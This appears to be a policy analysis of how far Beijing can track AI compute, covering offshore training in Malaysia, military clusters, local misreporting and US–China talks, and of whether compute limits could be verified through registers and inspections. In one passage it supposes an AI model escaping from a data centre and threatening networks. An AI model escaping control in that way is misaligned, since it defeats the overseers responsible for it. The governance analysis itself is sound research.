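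Much of this capacity is in Malaysia. ByteDance was to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips there through a cloud company called Aolani, and Nvidia said it had no objection, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. Ownership can be harder to trace. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the state of Johor, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Reuters found filings in Singapore showing that an Alibaba subsidiary had helped finance Speedmatrix. An official in Beijing counting Alibaba's chips would have to know about both Speedmatrix and the subsidiary.

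These chips are probably suitable for large training runs despite their distance from China, though ChinaTalk disagrees. Delay matters between the chips in a cluster, and those are all in the same building in Johor. The engineers in China only have to send the data and collect the finished model. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in March 2025 some flew to Malaysia with the data on hard drives and planned to bring the models home. By November, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-east Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). DeepSeek, which had bought many Nvidia chips before the American restrictions, trained in China.

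Only some Chinese rules apply to a company operating in Johor. MIIT's register and the 2025 survey don't cover facilities there, because officials collect the forms city by city. The Shanghai commission, for example, asked only about facilities in Shanghai. Data rules do apply. Companies may not take private data out of China, so they have to train models built around a Chinese client's records there. The CAC's filing rules apply only after training, if the company offers the model to the public in mainland China.

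Export rules cover some of the technology a company takes abroad. The law firm Han Kun observed in April 2026 that officials were examining not only changes of ownership but also whether core AI technology had in substance left the country. AsiaOne reported that the October draft would cover restricted models that a company deploys overseas. A developer that moves an existing model to a Malaysian subsidiary for further training might therefore have to register the transfer. A developer that trains a new model there from scratch would be creating the technology abroad, and what it would have to report is unclear.

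Beijing also has some knowledge of foreign clusters, because most of the H200s it allowed ByteDance and Tencent to buy had to stay outside the mainland. It can always question a company's managers in China. Its authority can also extend to companies that have left the country, as when it stopped Meta from buying the business behind Manus, which had already moved to Singapore.

Washington may soon know more about these overseas clusters than Beijing does. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence for any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). About 750 H100 chips, at about 16,000 units each, would reach that limit. Data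 centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence once the rule takes effect. If Washington refuses many of these licences, some training will return to China, where Beijing can find it more easily.

### Military computing

China's Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Civilian ministries are unlikely to have a full account of the computers on those networks. The forms and platforms described earlier are for companies and local authorities.

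Public records reveal little about the computing power the armed forces use. The American research organisation C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The chips were part of much larger contracts, so a search for Nvidia's name would miss any chips that the paperwork didn't mention. In October 2026 a university with close links to the army bought H200s, according to procurement records that Reuters examined. Purchases like these could support research projects but not a leading model.

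Larger machines could exist without appearing in such records. China has stopped entering its fastest supercomputers in the international TOP500 ranking. Foreign scientists learned about one of them, in Qingdao, largely from papers its users published in 2021. The National University of Defense Technology, which designed the Tianhe supercomputers, answers to the Central Military Commission.

Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, so he can find out which AI models the military is training if he asks, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Cyberspace Administration of China probably can't. A civilian law on large training runs would almost certainly exempt military work, and foreign governments would have no Chinese agency to ask about that work.

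### Sites below the reporting floor

A site just below the 100-rack minimum for MIIT's register could power about 200 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would produce 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. To reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time, an owner would have to buy 32,000 chips, spread them across about 160 such sites, and make the sites work together over ordinary network connections.

These unregistered sites matter more for small distilled models. The model in the earlier example took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which three such sites could do in about three months and one could do in under nine. Small clusters also most resemble Bitcoin mines, which survived China's mining ban partly because their operators scattered them.

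### Why local officials misreport

Local governments supply much of the data that Beijing relies on, and their officials' careers depend partly on those data. Inner Mongolia, now one of the computing hubs, admitted in January 2018 that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. A year earlier, the governor of Liaoning had said that cities and counties in the province faked their fiscal revenues from 2011 to 2014. Those officials exaggerated because their superiors rewarded growth. A city that has promised a certain number of EFLOPS has the same reason to count chips that are still in boxes or to quote their speed at a lower precision, which gives a higher figure.

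Exaggeration makes official totals unreliable, but to hide a cluster, officials need a reason to report too little. They had one in Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, where the party secretary, Xiao Yi, supported a cryptocurrency mining company that presented itself as a data business. The company ran more than 160,000 mining machines and used about a tenth of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. To conceal the mining, Xiao had departments falsify statistical reports and change how they classified the electricity. He received a life sentence in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power.

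Officials have similar reasons to misreport data on AI data centres. City officials who kept Nvidia chips in a state-funded project after the reported order of November 2025 would want to report fewer chips than the project had. The operator of a site that wastes electricity might understate its consumption to pass an efficiency test.

Shanghai's 2025 survey notice does little to discourage false reporting. It names no penalty for submitting a false figure, although it threatens severe punishment for leaking the results. Companies normally cannot change a figure after submitting it, so a company that finds a mistake has little reason to mention it. Because the returns are confidential, outsiders can't compare them with company accounts or satellite images. Automated reporting should make casual exaggeration harder, but it covers only the chips that somebody has connected to the system.

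### Can Beijing control its largest technology companies?

Between 2020 and 2022 Beijing showed that it could override any of the large technology companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Jack Ma's payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 Alibaba paid an antitrust fine of 18.2 billion yuan, about 1,800 times the maximum fine under the amended Cybersecurity Law. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York that June, although the Cyberspace Administration of China had reportedly suggested a delay. Within days regulators removed its app from Chinese app stores, and a year later they fined it 8 billion yuan.

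Didi's case suggests that managers may ignore informal guidance if they think the regulator isn't serious, but are unlikely to resist an order. The state's difficulty was the economic cost of the campaign. Investors in Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars while it lasted, and the government spent the following years trying to restore their confidence. In December 2023 the video game regulator published draft limits on players' spending. Tencent's shares fell by about 12% in a day, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website the next month.

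Policy on Nvidia's chips softened in much the same way. In September 2025 the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel their orders for Nvidia products and stop testing them. Fortune (2026) reported that officials asked some companies in January 2026 to halt orders for the H200. By July officials were ready to allow limited purchases. The companies had not openly defied them, though some trained models abroad while they waited. The companies' shortage of chips probably did more than lobbying to change officials' minds.

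The companies would probably comply with a demand for information about training runs, since it would burden them less than any of these measures. But before ordering a Chinese company to stop a run, officials would have to believe that the danger justified letting it fall behind its American competitors, and most of what they knew about the danger would come from the company itself.

They would also have to watch more than the famous AI laboratories. Meituan, best known for delivering food, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. A cluster of that size could reach 10^26 FLOP in 12 weeks if its chips were as fast as those in the previous section's example and ran at the same 35% utilisation.

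### Which gap could hide a frontier training run?

These gaps would matter most if Beijing required developers to report large training runs and one wanted to evade the rule. The table shows how long some of the hardware above would take to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. It uses ChinaTalk's figure that a B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, and assumes the same ratio for other Blackwell chips and eight chips in each B300 server.

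| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | 90,000 | About a month |
| 5,000 smuggled Blackwell chips in one cluster | 12,500 | Nearly 8 months |
| The 130 B300 servers in the Taiwanese case | 2,600 | About 3 years |
| One site just below MIIT's reporting floor | 200 | About 40 years |

Foreign data centres are the most serious gap. They have enough chips, renting them has been legal, and Chinese companies already train leading models there. A rule covering every developer based in China, wherever its chips were, would reduce the problem. However, Beijing would need the foreign data centre's records to check what the developer reported.

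Military computing ranks second among the gaps in the state's reach. A military cluster could be large enough for a frontier training run, and civilian officials could not inspect it. It ranks lower because there is little public evidence that such a cluster exists, and because the run would be hidden from the ministries but not from China's leaders.

Smuggled chips could support a large training run only if someone collected thousands of them in one place. DeepSeek may have done so. The Information reported that it was using several thousand Blackwell chips, and Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that a senior American official said they were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips from its model. If Washington knew roughly where the chips were, Beijing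 could surely have found out.

False local reports could help hide such a site, as they did in Fuzhou, but only while the local officials, the operator and the power company all kept quiet. Clusters below the reporting threshold matter least, because no plausible number of them could train a frontier model unnoticed.

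## Would Beijing use its control to limit dangerous AI, and could other governments rely on it?

Beijing would probably stop a Chinese company from releasing a model that its officials considered dangerous to China. It is much less likely to slow the development of such models while American companies keep developing theirs, and it has made no public commitment to do so. Other governments could rely on Chinese restraint only if they could check it for themselves, which would require letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres and chip factories. China and the United States began talks on AI risks in September 2026, but their published agenda doesn't include inspections.

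### What Xi Jinping has said

Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures to prevent loss of control, Xinhua (2026) reported. In September he told Donald Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026).

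Xi gave up little by making these statements, but they probably matter inside the bureaucracy. An official who wants the filing system to include tests for dangerous abilities can now cite the country's leader. The drafters of TC260's voluntary safety framework could do the same when they warned about loss of control in September.

The Shanghai speech was also about growth. Xinhua's report on the conference describes AI as a new engine of the world economy that should develop both quickly and steadily. The measures Xi announced included 5,000 training places, an international centre for AI applications and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Shortly before the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. None of the measures Xinhua reported would limit what a Chinese developer may train.

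### Industries that Beijing has halted

China's government has shut down or paused whole industries, at considerable cost to their investors. It banned cryptocurrency mining, and in July 2021 it barred companies from tutoring children in core school subjects for profit. Several large listed tutoring companies lost most of their business.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because Beijing wanted that industry to grow. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks on existing ones. It resumed approvals in October 2012 under stricter standards. China has also restricted dangerous research. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

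Beijing can clearly stop an activity it considers harmful. But in each of these cases China had little reason to fear that a rival would overtake it during the pause. No country gained a military advantage over China by allowing private tutoring, and several other countries also cut back their nuclear plans after Fukushima. The nuclear pause and the embryo law also came after something had gone wrong. These cases suggest that an AI accident in China might bring a rapid halt, but they are weak evidence that Beijing would stop a training run as a precaution.

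### Reasons to keep going

The government has tied much of its economic policy to AI. A State Council plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Xinhua puts the core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, with more than 6,200 companies. A limit on training could coexist with much of the adoption plan, because companies could still use the models they already have. It would conflict more directly with Beijing's aim of matching the best American models.

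China's armed forces also want better AI. The country's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Xi and Trump had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this. Even if both armies follow the reported agreement, they can make their models as capable as they like, provided a person gives the final order.

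Fear of falling behind is probably the strongest reason Beijing would not limit dangerous AI on its own. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). If only China paused, it would fall further behind every month. Bessent gave Beijing no reason to expect an American pause, saying that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

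The evidence suggests that Beijing would accept limits on development only if Washington accepted them too, or after an accident that frightened China's leaders. Neither condition would be necessary for it to restrict the release of a particular model.

### Controlling speech and controlling dangerous abilities

China's strict control over what chatbots say is poor evidence that it would limit what they can do. The content tests in the CAC's filing system would hold back a model that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen protests frankly, even if it refuses to help with hacking. A model that won't discuss the protests but can break into a hospital's network would get through, unless officials had added a test of its hacking ability.

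Beijing's incentives for censoring a model's political speech also differ from its incentives for limiting the model's abilities. Forbidden political speech threatens the Communist Party directly, and censoring it takes a developer some staff time and perhaps causes a delay. Limiting a model's abilities would sacrifice the economic and military benefits that led Beijing to support the developer. A model that is good at hacking could also be useful to China's intelligence services.

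Officials might therefore keep a dangerous model from the public but continue to use it themselves. That would help foreign governments that are mainly worried about criminals, who could not download the model, but not those worried about Chinese state hackers or a laboratory losing control of a model during training. The export rule proposed in October would similarly restrict the transfer of powerful models abroad but not their development.

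Beijing's interests are closest to those of other governments on the risk of losing control of an AI system. A model that escaped from a data centre in Inner Mongolia would threaten Chinese networks first, and it would challenge the Communist Party, which tolerates no rivals. But this interest will affect officials' decisions only if they believe the danger is real.

### Does self-sufficiency destroy the leverage for an agreement?

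Some researchers see foreign control of the chip supply as the foundation for any later agreement on computing power. Belfield proposes four institutions, and access to advanced chips is a key reason to take part in each. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for a worldwide "pause button". Its eleven mechanisms, including chip licences, chip registers and production limits, each target a narrow point in the supply chain. Ansari warns that the opportunity shrinks as chip production spreads, as do Scher and colleagues.

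China can't make as many advanced chips as it wants. By their reasoning, the United States and its allies could supply them in return for inspections and limits on training. Once China makes enough of its own, that offer loses its value, and so does the threat to cut off supplies if China breaks the agreement.

China still cannot make enough AI chips. Bessent said in November that China's chips were "probably many years behind", and large companies such as ByteDance still want Nvidia's. Yet he said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. Beijing has itself been limiting H200 imports, so it is already refusing some of what Washington could offer.

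Washington also shows little sign of wanting to make the trade. The United States kept chip export controls out of its September talks with China on AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months later, the United States tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. It has used its control over chips mainly to hold China back, so Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that admitting inspectors would end the restrictions.

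Governments can also reach verified agreements without controlling each other's supplies. The United States and the Soviet Union each built their own missiles, but in 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors from each country visited the other's bases to check. Even if China made all its own chips, Washington could similarly offer to limit American AI training if China limited its own.

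An agreement would still be possible if China became self-sufficient in chips, but it would be harder to enforce because other governments would lose leverage. A state that depends on imported chips can't replace its aging clusters if it breaks an agreement and loses its supply. A self-sufficient China could expel the inspectors and keep building. The United States could respond by lifting the limits on its own developers, which might deter Beijing but would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

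### Would a state that can count its chips be a better partner?

A government can't enforce a limit on AI training in places it cannot monitor. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose relies on each country's police and intelligence agencies to find chips, partly through compulsory reporting, electricity records and whistleblowers. China already has much of what it would need. It registers large sites, collects data from many of them and can have a data centre's power cut off within days. On this view, better Chinese oversight would benefit everyone, because it would let Beijing keep a promise to limit training if it made one.

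With strong oversight, Beijing also could not convincingly claim ignorance if someone trained a forbidden model on 50,000 chips in China. A government with weak control over its territory might really not know, and other countries would have to decide whether to punish it for incompetence.

A government that knows where every cluster is can also choose which ones to leave off a list. The power company, the chipmaker and the local police would help hide a training run the state had approved, whereas a company acting alone would have to deceive all three. Chinese journalists and courts would be unlikely to expose it. Good domestic control therefore makes accidental violations less likely but makes deliberate violations by the state easier to hide. Its value to other governments depends on whether they can check the results.

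### The fear of strengthening an authoritarian government

Others worry about what such oversight would do inside China. Sastry and colleagues warned that badly designed compute controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the present course is riskier. They list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the dangers of AI itself.

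The state would learn little about ordinary citizens from a register of chips. The customer data that Xiamen collects are more sensitive, since officials could see that a university department or a small charity had rented chips and how heavily it used them. A government that approves every large training run could also refuse a company because its founder had criticised the party. Beijing can already do most of this by other means, as its treatment of Alibaba and Didi showed, so a foreign agreement would only modestly increase its power over companies.

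An international agreement might increase Beijing's power over everyone else. The plan by Scher and colleagues would restrict the training of new models but let governments keep using existing ones. China could therefore continue running its surveillance systems while citing the agreement as a respectable reason to monitor who uses advanced chips.

Negotiators could reduce this risk by limiting what they ask China to collect. An inspector needs to know how many chips a site has and whether they are training a large model, but usually not who the site's smaller customers are. Beijing could still collect the extra data and say the agreement required it, which is a harder problem to solve.

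### How nuclear safeguards separate accounts from inspections

Domestic oversight lets a government learn what is happening on its territory, while verification gives other governments a reason to believe its reports. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the difference to taxation, where an employer may withhold the tax but an auditor later checks the books. In an international agreement, the auditor has to be independent of both the government and the company.

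The clearest model is the system of nuclear safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must keep accounts of their nuclear material. Each facility records what arrives, what leaves and what remains at a regular stocktake, and the government sends reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit to count fuel rods, weigh containers, take samples for analysis and compare the results with the facility's records. Between visits, cameras and numbered seals show whether anyone has moved the material.

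North Korea showed why both parts are necessary. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had done so several times. When the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites the following year, North Korea refused and announced it would leave the treaty. The inspectors could not force their way in, but other governments learned that its accounts were false.

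Inspectors can also miss a programme if they look only where a government sends them. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons partly in undeclared buildings at sites they had been visiting. The IAEA later introduced an additional agreement that gives it wider access and lets it look for traces of nuclear material in undeclared places.

China has little experience of the full system, because the treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state and China opens only a few civilian facilities it selects. It has accepted more inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times. That convention also lets a member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member has done so.

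### Applying safeguards to a chip register

A chip register like Xiamen's, extended to the whole country, would do the job of a state's nuclear accounts. Foreign inspectors would need a copy, the right to choose which chips to check, and access to the buildings. They would then compare the register with the factories' records:

**chips at the start + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped = chips that should be in the country**

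The IAEA designs its checks to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a first bomb might need. A compute agreement would need a similar figure. With the chips and 35% utilisation in the earlier training example, a developer needs about 46,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Buyers in China received about 4 million AI chips in 2025. If all were as fast as those in the example, that year's accounts would have to be accurate to about 1% to show that enough chips for one such run were missing.

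Inspectors could detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample. If an owner had secretly moved 46,000 of 4 million registered chips, inspectors who picked 260 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A lower limit on training would make the task much harder, because a run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 460 of these chips. Inspectors would then have to check around 26,000 chips to have the same chance of finding one missing. They would also have to rule out honest mistakes in the register.

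Sampling works only for chips on the list. Only factory and import records could reveal unregistered chips, and those records would not include smuggled ones.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items and can carry serial numbers. But how a chip is used matters as much as where it is. Laboratories can often detect traces of past use on nuclear equipment, while a chip used last month to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need reliable records made at the time.

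### What outsiders could check

Foreign governments can already find the largest sites without China's help. Satellites show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. These methods work well for large sites, such as Huawei's 170-megawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia, but badly for small ones. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which a satellite could easily miss. Nobody has published figures on how often governments would mistake other work for AI training if they monitored only power use.

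Estimating factory output from outside is harder still. Huawei delivered about four times as many AI chips in 2025 as American officials had expected it to make, though some may have come from earlier stock. An error that large is more than enough to hide several frontier clusters. Inspectors inside SMIC's factories could count the wafers and the working chips cut from them. But Washington would then also learn how well its restrictions on chipmaking equipment are working, which Beijing would be very reluctant to reveal.

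Records from the chips would be the most informative and the hardest to trust. Ansari separates three kinds of opponent: companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. A company trying to fool Beijing might alter a log, while Beijing could try to fool foreign inspectors by having Huawei build false counters into every chip. Chinese officials would have the same worry about counters in Nvidia's chips, so each side would have reason to reject the other's equipment.

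A monitoring device whose design both sides could examine might solve this. For example, the separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure could use open-source security designs. Ansari argues that such devices don't need to be impossible to break as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard for the IAEA's seals. But the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. These include counters that measure training and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

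Belfield describes a simpler method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't solve its puzzle in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about what the chip is computing, which should make the method easier for China to accept.

| Evidence | What outsiders could learn | What they would miss | What China would have to reveal |
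|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Location and rough size of large sites | Small sites and the type of work | Nothing |
| Electricity records | The most chips a site could be running | The type of work, and power from unmetered generators | Meter readings for each site |
| Factory records | How many chips China makes | Smuggled chips and output from secret factories | SMIC's output and its share of working chips |
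| Inspections | Whether registered chips are in place | Sites that nobody has declared or suspected | Access to companies' clusters |
| Records from chips and jobs | Whether the chips trained a large model | Work that someone has disguised or deleted | Job histories and perhaps the size of models |

Military computing would be the most sensitive part of an agreement, because covering it would require both countries to admit inspectors to some of their most secret buildings. But if the agreement left it out, either country could move a forbidden run to an army data centre. They might agree to let inspectors measure a building's power use and heat from outside, and to allow entry only if the readings suggested a large cluster.

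### Belfield's four institutions in a self-sufficient China

Belfield's plan starts with domestic rules. Developers would notify their government of large training runs, and later would have to show that a run was safe before starting it. The government would also require stronger protection against theft, audit data centres and eventually decide which high-risk models could be released. None of this requires foreign chips. China already has a version of release approval in the CAC's filing system, but it does not require advance notice of training.

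An International AI Agency would then help governments test models and make their rules more alike. It would later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would spread the technology's benefits as well as guard against its dangers. China might welcome the first job, which resembles what it wants from its own World AI Cooperation Organization. It would be harder to persuade China to accept the inspections, because the agency would grow out of a network of safety institutes in the United States and friendly countries.

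The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, depends most on foreign control of supply. Only countries whose rules the agency had approved could import advanced chips. An international register would give each chip a unique identity, and auditors would track it from owner to owner. If China made its own chips, it could ignore the import ban. The register would also omit Chinese chips unless Beijing chose to add them. MIIT's existing identifiers would not be enough, because they label pools of capacity instead of individual chips.

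Belfield's last proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train the most advanced models together. Agreements with adversaries would come only in the project's final phase. This would look to Beijing like a coalition of rivals building the most powerful AI without China, and would give China a strong reason to start a similar project with its own chips.

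The order of these steps therefore matters more now than when Belfield wrote. Domestic rules and shared testing could still include China. If the allied project and the import ban came first, they would probably confirm Beijing's belief that it needs to supply itself, without giving anyone information about its clusters.

### An agreement that would monitor clusters above 16 chips

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, and they would press other countries to join. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, since developers could otherwise train more capable models within the same limits.

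Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips might take over some of the inspectors' work.

The limit of 16 chips works better for the ban on large runs than for the approval rule on smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval undetected, but it could not complete a prohibited run within a useful time.

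China's present oversight does not cover clusters nearly that small. MIIT's register starts at sites that could power about 200 H100s, some 12 times the limit of 16. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts and fit in two ordinary servers, which a hospital or university laboratory might own. One of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems would be about 19 times the limit. To comply, Beijing would have to find and move many small clusters that it has never asked anyone to report, and smuggled chips would be among the hardest to find.

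Training DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the draft's proposed maximum. China would have to stop its developers from exceeding that maximum and admit foreign inspectors to almost all its AI data centres. The United States would have to do the same and, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, give up its technological lead. Chinese leaders might welcome that, unless American companies could keep using better models they had trained before the agreement.

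Chinese self-sufficiency affects the draft agreement's requirements more than its feasibility. The draft calls for tracking new chips through a small number of manufacturers. More of those manufacturers would be in China, so Beijing would have to let inspectors into factories as well as data centres. If a smaller country refused to join, the United States and China could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt its AI development. Neither could safely use force against the other, so the agreement would last only as long as both countries wanted it.

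Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not exist. Delay has since made the technical part harder. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), a run at the 10^24 limit can now achieve what took 6 × 10^24 a year ago, which is more compute than was used for DeepSeek-R1.

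### US–China talks in December 2026

The official talks are far less ambitious. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, Stanciuc reported. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

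When Xi visited the White House that week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The next round of the dialogue was due in November.

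The Chinese side hoped to make the reporting channel more specific. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that a person involved in the Chinese side's negotiations said the November round should take up concrete problems. The account suggested agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and setting rules on which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to do so. A duty to report, with consequences for failing to do so, would be a small step towards verification, though each government would still decide what to tell the other.

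Bessent described a looser arrangement on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). For now, Trump is therefore at least as large an obstacle to a binding agreement as Xi. Xi risks little by calling for cooperation while Trump refuses the kind of limits that would test Xi's sincerity.

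It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published by the Chinese magazine Caixin). That would be a natural subject, because Beijing already has a procedure for reviewing public chatbots, both governments have shown interest in testing, and they could compare tests without counting chips.

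Analysts warned in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that new American limits on Chinese access to chips could still damage the talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
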